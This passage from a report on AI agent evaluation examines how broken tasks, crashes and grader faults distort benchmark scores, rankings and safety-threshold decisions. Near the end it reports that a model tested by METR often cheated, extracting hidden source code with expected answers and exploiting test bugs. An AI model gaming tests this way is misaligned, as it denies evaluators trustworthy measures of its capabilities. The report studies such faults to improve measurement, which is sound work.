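### Rescue and placebo messages

Judging by the logs, Flash missed the value because it kept trying to log in through SSH, a protocol for remote access, without credentials. The information it needed was on services that use HTTP, the protocol of ordinary websites.

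To test this explanation, Shao and colleagues generated 92 environments, each from its own seed, a number that fixes the random details. They ran the agent three times in each one, using the version with eight intermediate steps. In the "rescue" run, a message after the second completed command told the agent which services used HTTP and which used SSH. In the "placebo" run, the message had the same number of bytes and lines but no useful information. The third run had no message. They included the placebo because any interruption might change what an agent does next, whatever the message says.

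The rescue message didn't include the value's location, any password or the later steps. The team had first tried a different rescue, reminding the agent of the value just before the value was needed. They learned little from this, because only two of five pairs of runs got far enough to receive the reminder, and those two pairs succeeded with or without it.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
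|---|---|---|
| Valid rescue–placebo pairs | 87 | 91 |
| Reached exposure with the rescue message | 83 (95.4%) | 72 (79.1%) |
| Reached exposure with the placebo | 57 (65.5%) | 90 (98.9%) |
| Pairs in which only the rescue run reached it | 29 | 1 |
| Pairs in which only the placebo run reached it | 3 | 19 |
| Solved after exposure, all three conditions | 205 of 210 (97.6%) | 90 of 249 (36.1%) |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two runs of a pair had different outcomes in 32 cases, which split 29 to 3. If the content of the message made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about three times in a million. The rescue message also did much better than no message. Over the 90 seeds where both runs were valid, exposure occurred in 95.6% of runs with the rescue message and 72.2% of runs with no message.

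The agent failed because it had trouble finding where to look, not because a service was broken. The hint wouldn't have helped if the HTTP services had been down, and the team had confirmed beforehand that each task had a working solution. These were capability failures and belong in the agent's overall success rate, but they aren't evidence of a bad memory.

A failure before exposure can thus be a fault or a lack of skill, and the checkpoint alone doesn't show which. If a dead server had caused the failures, the log would also have ended without the third checkpoint. An evaluator who suspects a dead server can use the same design, with a server restart as the rescue in only one run of each pair.

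### The same hint with a newer model

The hint made Gemini 3.7 Flash, the newer model, perform worse. The model found the value in 90 of 91 placebo runs but in only 72 runs with the hint. The study doesn't establish why. If an evaluator had permanently added the hint to the prompt to help the older model, the newer one would have looked about 20 percentage points worse at this step.

The two models also failed at different stages. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always finished the task once it had seen the value, but Gemini 3.7 Flash finished only 36% of the time after seeing it. With the placebo, the newer model solved the task in 44.0% of runs and the older one in 64.4%.

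It is suspicious when a newer model does worse than its predecessor, though it may really be worse at the later steps. METR's guidelines say that a model shouldn't be noticeably worse at basic agent skills than earlier generations, and Kirgis and colleagues searched for flawed tasks partly by looking for ones that stronger agents failed more often. Shao and colleagues deliberately kept all settings the same, including a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply and a rule that ends a run after 12 protocol errors in a row. If a model writes longer replies, that limit could cut off the end of a command. The published results don't show that this happened, but an evaluator would want to rule it out before concluding that the model has a poor memory.

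An evaluator can reuse the checkpoints and the experiment on a newer model, but not the conclusion. The same limit applies to any finding that depends on a model's behavior, including format errors and refusals. A diagnosis of the environment stays valid longer. A task with no server or a missing file will also be broken for the next model, as long as the setup stays the same.

### Keeping crashes out of the comparison

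When the experiment's own software crashed, Shao and colleagues recorded the run as an infrastructure failure, separately from runs in which the agent worked normally but didn't solve the task. They kept each run's history in an append-only log and didn't repeat or replace the crashed runs. Seven of the 276 Gemini 2.5 Flash runs and three of the 276 Gemini 3.7 Flash runs crashed, so the comparisons cover 87 and 91 pairs instead of 92.

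METR's guidelines would have allowed the team to fix the problem and rerun those tasks. Rerunning gives more complete data, but it also lets evaluators repeat only the runs whose results they dislike. With so few crashes, it is safer not to rerun them.

Five of Gemini 2.5 Flash's seven crashes were in placebo runs, two were in runs without a message and none were in rescue runs. If placebo and rescue runs were equally likely to crash, all five of their crashes would fall in one group about 6% of the time, so the difference could be chance. But, as with the hung runs in CTFusion, struggling agents may issue more commands and so run into more crashes, and leaving those runs out could then distort the comparison.

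The team calculated the result under both extremes. If all five missing placebo runs had reached exposure, the evidence for the hint would be as strong as before, and if none had, it would be stronger. The original plan didn't say what to do with crashed runs. Before looking at the outcomes, Shao and colleagues decided to exclude them, and they disclose the change.

### Limits of the experiment, and planted faults

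The experiment took 276 runs to test one explanation for one model on one task. It showed that confusion about protocols was a cause of the missed exposure, but other causes may have contributed. The experiment also depended on the task having a known path. In Zero Energy, AISI's cyber range without a planted attack route, nobody could have listed in advance the discoveries an agent had to make. An agent that found an unexpected way in might skip several checkpoints and appear to have made no progress.

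Lia and Roy Dipta run the reverse experiment with their everyday apps, taking a working task and breaking something on purpose. In one version of a task, an app returns an error after the agent changes something, without indicating whether the change went through. Everything else is identical to the normal version, so the difference in success rates is the effect of that one error. The error made the weaker models fail 34% of the tasks they had passed before. The task isn't broken, because a careful agent can check whether the change went through before trying again.

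The same method could produce the reliability figures that hacking evaluations need. An evaluator could take tasks whose solution scripts pass, switch off the target server in half of the runs, and mix the logs from those runs with logs from failed runs where the server worked. The evaluator would then know which servers were off, and could count how many of them a log reader finds and how many working servers it wrongly reports as faulty.

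## How faults change a reported score

An evaluator who knows roughly how many tasks are broken and how many runs crash can estimate how much these faults lower a score. Let b be the share of broken tasks, r the chance that an occasional fault ruins a run, and s the agent's success rate on working tasks when no fault ruins the run. If ruined runs count as failures, the expected score is (1 − b)(1 − r)s.

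Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of sound runs, but 5% of the tasks are broken and 10% of runs are ruined. Its expected score is then 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or 68.4%. The evaluator can recover the 80% by dividing 68.4% by 0.95 × 0.90.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that every agent fails every broken task, but a faulty task is often still solvable and only harder than it should be. Buchanan and colleagues found that only five of the 28 repaired tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 went from a pass rate of at most 15% to more than 50%. Those five account for 62.7% of the total change in pass rates among the repaired tasks. Counting only them as broken gives a b of about 6%, which is more realistic for this benchmark than the 31% that comes from treating all 28 as impossible.

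Some faulty tasks instead give credit to any agent. If a share g of the tasks does this and no runs crash, the expected score becomes g + (1 − b − g)s. With b and g both at 5%, an agent with an s of 20% scores 23%, and one with an s of 80% scores 77%.

The Terminal-Bench repairs had a similar pattern. The two weakest of 19 agents lost accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold ended up more than 7 points above the overall trend. Buchanan and colleagues point out that 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, so weak agents rarely solved them even after the repair. That explains why those agents gained little, but not why they lost accuracy. The losses could be due to chance or to the repairs that removed undeserved credit.

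The formula also treats ruined runs as a random sample of all runs. If most of them would have failed anyway, as Anthropic concluded from its memory experiment, dividing by 1 − r overcorrects. The extra memory in that experiment also raised s, and the formula leaves out that gain.

Finally, r may depend on the agent as well as the test, as it did when D-CIPHER lost 37% of its runs to hung commands and EnIGMA lost 20%.

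### What repetition repairs

The table compares how occasional faults and broken tasks would affect three scores for a hypothetical agent that has a 50% chance of solving each task and attempts each one five times. One of the scores, pass^5, is the share of tasks that the agent solves in all five runs.

| Score | No faults | 20% of runs ruined | 5% of tasks broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over runs | 50.0% | 40.0% | 47.5% |
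| pass@5 (at least one success) | 96.9% | 92.2% | 92.0% |
| pass^5 (five successes) | 3.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

Repeating runs makes up for occasional faults only under pass@k, and it never recovers a broken task. It doesn't correct the average score, so a hundred runs per task would still give the wrong figure of 40%, with less random error.

Under pass^k, occasional faults lower the score more as the number of runs grows, because one crash fails the task. If s is 95%, pass^5 is 77% without faults and 60% if 5% of runs crash. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting pass@k as an optimistic bound and pass^k as a pessimistic one. This is good advice for describing an agent's consistency, but a low pass^k may instead be due to faults in the evaluator's servers.

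Broken tasks can also lower pass^k sharply. On the airline section of τ-bench, Kirgis and colleagues found that the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when they excluded the flawed half of the tasks. If no agent had solved a flawed task in all five attempts, the average would have doubled to 41.6%, so the flawed tasks behaved almost like the broken tasks in the formula. This is partly because the team began its search for flaws with tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time.

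The table assumes that all tasks are equally hard for the agent. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft US guidance on AI testing, objects to this kind of averaging because an accuracy figure doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time or different ones. If an agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass@5 is 49.98% even with 20% of runs ruined, almost the same as the 50% it would score without faults. Most agents probably fall between this case and the one in the table.

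### Faults matter more as agents improve

A broken task lowers a weak agent's score only slightly, because the agent would probably have failed the task anyway. In the next table, the share of broken tasks stays at 5% and no runs crash.

| Success rate on working tasks | Reported score | Points lost | Share of failures due to broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.0% | 1.0 | 6% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 2.5 | 10% |
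| 80% | 76.0% | 4.0 | 21% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 4.8 | 51% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 5.0 | 84% |

Most failures of an agent that scores 20% on a benchmark are real, so an evaluator who reads its failed runs may reasonably conclude that the benchmark is sound. When an agent scores 95% on the same benchmark, faults in the test cause half of its failures. InterCode-CTF may already have reached this stage, since up to three of Claude Opus 4.5's five failures there may have been on impossible tasks.

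METR had the same problem when measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it doesn't report the horizon for a 99% success rate partly because the result would be much more sensitive to potentially broken tasks. If even 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99% on the full set.

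Some grading errors have little effect until a model is good enough to produce the answers that the grader wrongly rejects. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a METR task set, that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, overly strict limits on numerical answers led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

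### Five remedies and the errors they add

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once each and solves 60, and the evaluator then finds that 10 of the 40 failed tasks are broken.

| Remedy | Score | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the ten tasks and run them | 60% to 70% | The repaired tasks may be easier or harder than the originals |
| Rerun them unchanged | 60% | Helps only if the fault was occasional |
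| Exclude them | 66.7% | Wrong exclusions raise the score |
| Count them as failures | 60% | The score understates the agent's skill |
| Report a range | 60% to 70% | The range may be too wide to be useful |

Repair is the best remedy if somebody understands the task well enough. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that every task now has a successful run, including several that nobody had solved before. But a repair can also hide a fault. Buchanan and colleagues found that some proposed repairs merely loosened the grader until the symptom disappeared, and they preferred to fix the cause. In the query-optimize task, for example, the grader required the agent to leave a database file byte-for-byte unchanged, but the instructions didn't mention this. They added the requirement to the instructions and left the grader strict. When a repair changed a task's difficulty, they documented the change instead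 of adjusting the task to restore the old pass rate.

Rerunning is a suitable remedy for crashes and outages, and it is fair if the evaluator repeats every affected run, whatever its result. Zhu and colleagues recommend ending the whole evaluation when an outside service is interrupted. This is expensive, but it means that nobody has to decide which runs to repeat.

Excluding the ten broken tasks gives 60 out of 90, or 66.7%. This is correct for the working tasks, but it's a good estimate for the whole benchmark only if the agent would have done about equally well on the other ten. If those were harder and the agent would have solved only three, the full score would have been 63%. If the evaluator also wrongly removes five working tasks that the agent failed, the score rises to 60 out of 85, or 70.6%, which is higher than the 70% the agent would have scored by solving all ten broken tasks.

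Such mistakes are likely if software makes the decision. The audit tool that Buchanan and colleagues built had a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%, measured against the final list of repairs. By these figures, it flagged about 35 tasks, of which 20 needed repair. Excluding every flagged task would have removed 15 that the maintainers did not repair and kept eight faulty ones. The team uses the tool only to suggest tasks for human review.

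Counting faulty runs as failures requires no judgement and gives a lower bound on the score, provided that no task gives undeserved credit. Assuming that every disputed run would have succeeded gives an upper bound. Reporting both bounds is the most honest option when nobody can establish what went wrong, but the range is sometimes very wide.

METR (2026) had this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Some of its methods exploited bugs in the test. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways from the same data.

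| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours, but it considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

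### Why checking only failures raises scores

Every method of finding faults produces some false alarms. Suppose a test has no faults, an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, and a reviewer mistakenly discards 10% of the runs they read, believing them faulty. If the reviewer reads only the 40 failures, they discard four, and the score rises to 60 out of 96, or 62.5%. If they read all 100 runs, they discard four failures and six passes, and the score is 54 out of 90, which is still 60%. The false alarms remove valid runs in both cases, but they raise the score only when the reviewer reads just the failures.

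The effect grows quickly with the false-alarm rate. At GPT-5's rate of 48% on τ-bench, discarding every flagged failure would raise a score from 60% to 74%.

Rerunning only failures has a similar effect. If the agent has a 60% chance on each task, a second attempt at its 40 failures adds about 24 successes, for a score of 84%. This is its pass@2, so comparing it with another agent's single-run score would be misleading. Rerunning even a few suspicious failures raises the score slightly, because some may become successes and the original successes are not rerun.

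Checking only failed runs also can't uncover undeserved passes. Suppose that five of the 100 tasks are impossible and another five give credit to any agent. Removing only the impossible tasks raises the score from 60% to 63.2%, while removing all ten gives 55 out of 90, or 61.1%.

Reading every log may take too much work, but a random sample of passes would show whether they have the same faults. Buchanan and colleagues describe a more thorough check of 34 tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 benchmarks. Their tool flagged 14 tasks, and the Harbor team reviewed all 34 by hand. The team confirmed 12 of the flags and found defects the tool had missed, including a wrong reference answer and a grader that could give different results for the same work.

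### When rankings change

If b and r are the same for every agent, the formula multiplies all scores by the same number, which shrinks the gaps between agents but keeps their order. With 5% of tasks broken and 5% of runs ruined, a 4-point lead becomes 3.6 points, which is a little harder to distinguish from chance.

Rankings can change when faults affect agents unequally. If lost runs count as failures, an agent that succeeds in 80% of fault-free runs but loses 10% of its runs to faults scores 72.0%. A weaker agent that succeeds in 76% of fault-free runs but loses only 2% scores 74.5% and appears to be better.

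In the Terminal-Bench audit, the repairs changed the order of the 19 agents only modestly. The rankings before and after had a Spearman correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. But individual scores moved by up to 12 points, and agents moved by up to three places. A buyer could have relied on the old leaderboard to tell the best agent from the worst, but not to choose between agents ranked next to each other.

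Time limits aren't necessarily faults, but they can change how agents rank in the same way. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex scaffold than with Terminus-2 under the standard limits. Most of that gap closed when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, so the standard test had mainly measured which scaffold was faster. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

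A few undeserved passes can change many leaderboard positions. Zhu and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified that found agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks with incorrect solutions, which made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. Agents near the top often have similar scores, so a few points can change their order.

Excluding tasks can change rankings too, even if the evaluator excludes the same tasks for every model. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) reports that leaving these out makes little difference to most models' 50% time horizons but lowers that of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%. The public tasks weren't broken, but excluding any group of tasks on which one model is unusually strong might have a similar effect.

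### Capability thresholds

Some safety decisions depend on whether a model has reached a certain level of ability, so a small error near that level can matter more than a large one far from it. Suppose a developer adds safeguards once a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks. A model that would solve 65% without any faults would score only 58.7% if 5% of the tasks were broken and 5% of runs crashed, and the developer would wrongly leave the safeguards off.

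More data reduces only the uncertainty due to chance, so a confidence interval around the 58.7% would include 60% in a small test but not in a very large one. AI 800-3, a report by NIST, the US standards agency, uses data from 22 language models on three benchmarks and describes statistical models that often measure the uncertainty of test scores more precisely. More precise intervals are useful for comparing language models, but they can't reveal faults such as a server outage.

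A score of zero needs particular care because faults weaken it as evidence that a model lacks an ability. If an agent fails ten sound runs at a hard task, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate is below 26%. If two of the ten runs crashed, only eight count, and the limit rises to 31%. If the task was broken, the ten failures don't rule out any success rate, even 100%. A developer who wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore needs evidence that the task works, and should use the upper end of any range given for the success rate. Someone claiming that the model has the ability should use the lower end.

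Although GPT-5.6 Sol's measured time horizon ranged from 11 hours to over 270, METR judged that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This was sensible when the main measurement had failed, but it made the judgement depend partly on OpenAI's tests of its own model.

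### What official guidance says

Official bodies have begun to publish advice on testing AI, but they leave most decisions about invalid runs to the evaluator. CAISI, part of NIST, released a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guidelines are voluntary and cover both language models and agents. The draft has a section on debugging evaluations and common bugs, according to the Princeton researchers' comment. It also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each task as well as the total, and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

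Results for each task are probably the most useful of these for dealing with faults. If a task later turns out to be broken, readers can remove it and recalculate every model's score, which they can't do with a single percentage.

The Princeton researchers want the draft to include a warning that faulty tasks may distort measures of reliability even more than accuracy. For example, an agent that is confident in a correct answer will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from τ-bench, the agents' measured ability to predict their own success improved in almost every case.

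*Best Practice* (2026) addresses invalid results more directly. It is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It tells evaluators to document any problems they find, assess whether to rerun the affected parts, and record what they did about them. It doesn't specify when to exclude a run or count it as a failure. Tests of agents are formally outside its scope, although it says many of its practices apply to them.

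Two of the guide's recommendations could raise scores if evaluators apply them carelessly. The first is to read transcripts, particularly those of failed runs or strange outputs. This is an efficient way to find bugs, but evaluators who exclude runs because of bugs they find this way also need to check the successful runs. The second is to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. Evaluators who investigate only results lower than the developer's will tend to correct only errors that lowered their scores.

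NAAIMES also suggests numbering the versions of a test, with bug fixes as the smallest kind of change. Readers can then trace a score to the exact version, but calling a bug fix minor can be misleading, since the Terminal-Bench repairs moved some scores by 12 points. When fixes change scores this much, evaluators need to rerun older models before comparing them with newer ones.

The guide's glossary describes preregistration as best practice. Evaluators who preregister document and approve their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they begin work with the model. The preregistration could also state which errors make a run invalid, how many reruns the evaluators will allow, and how they will score a task that still doesn't work.
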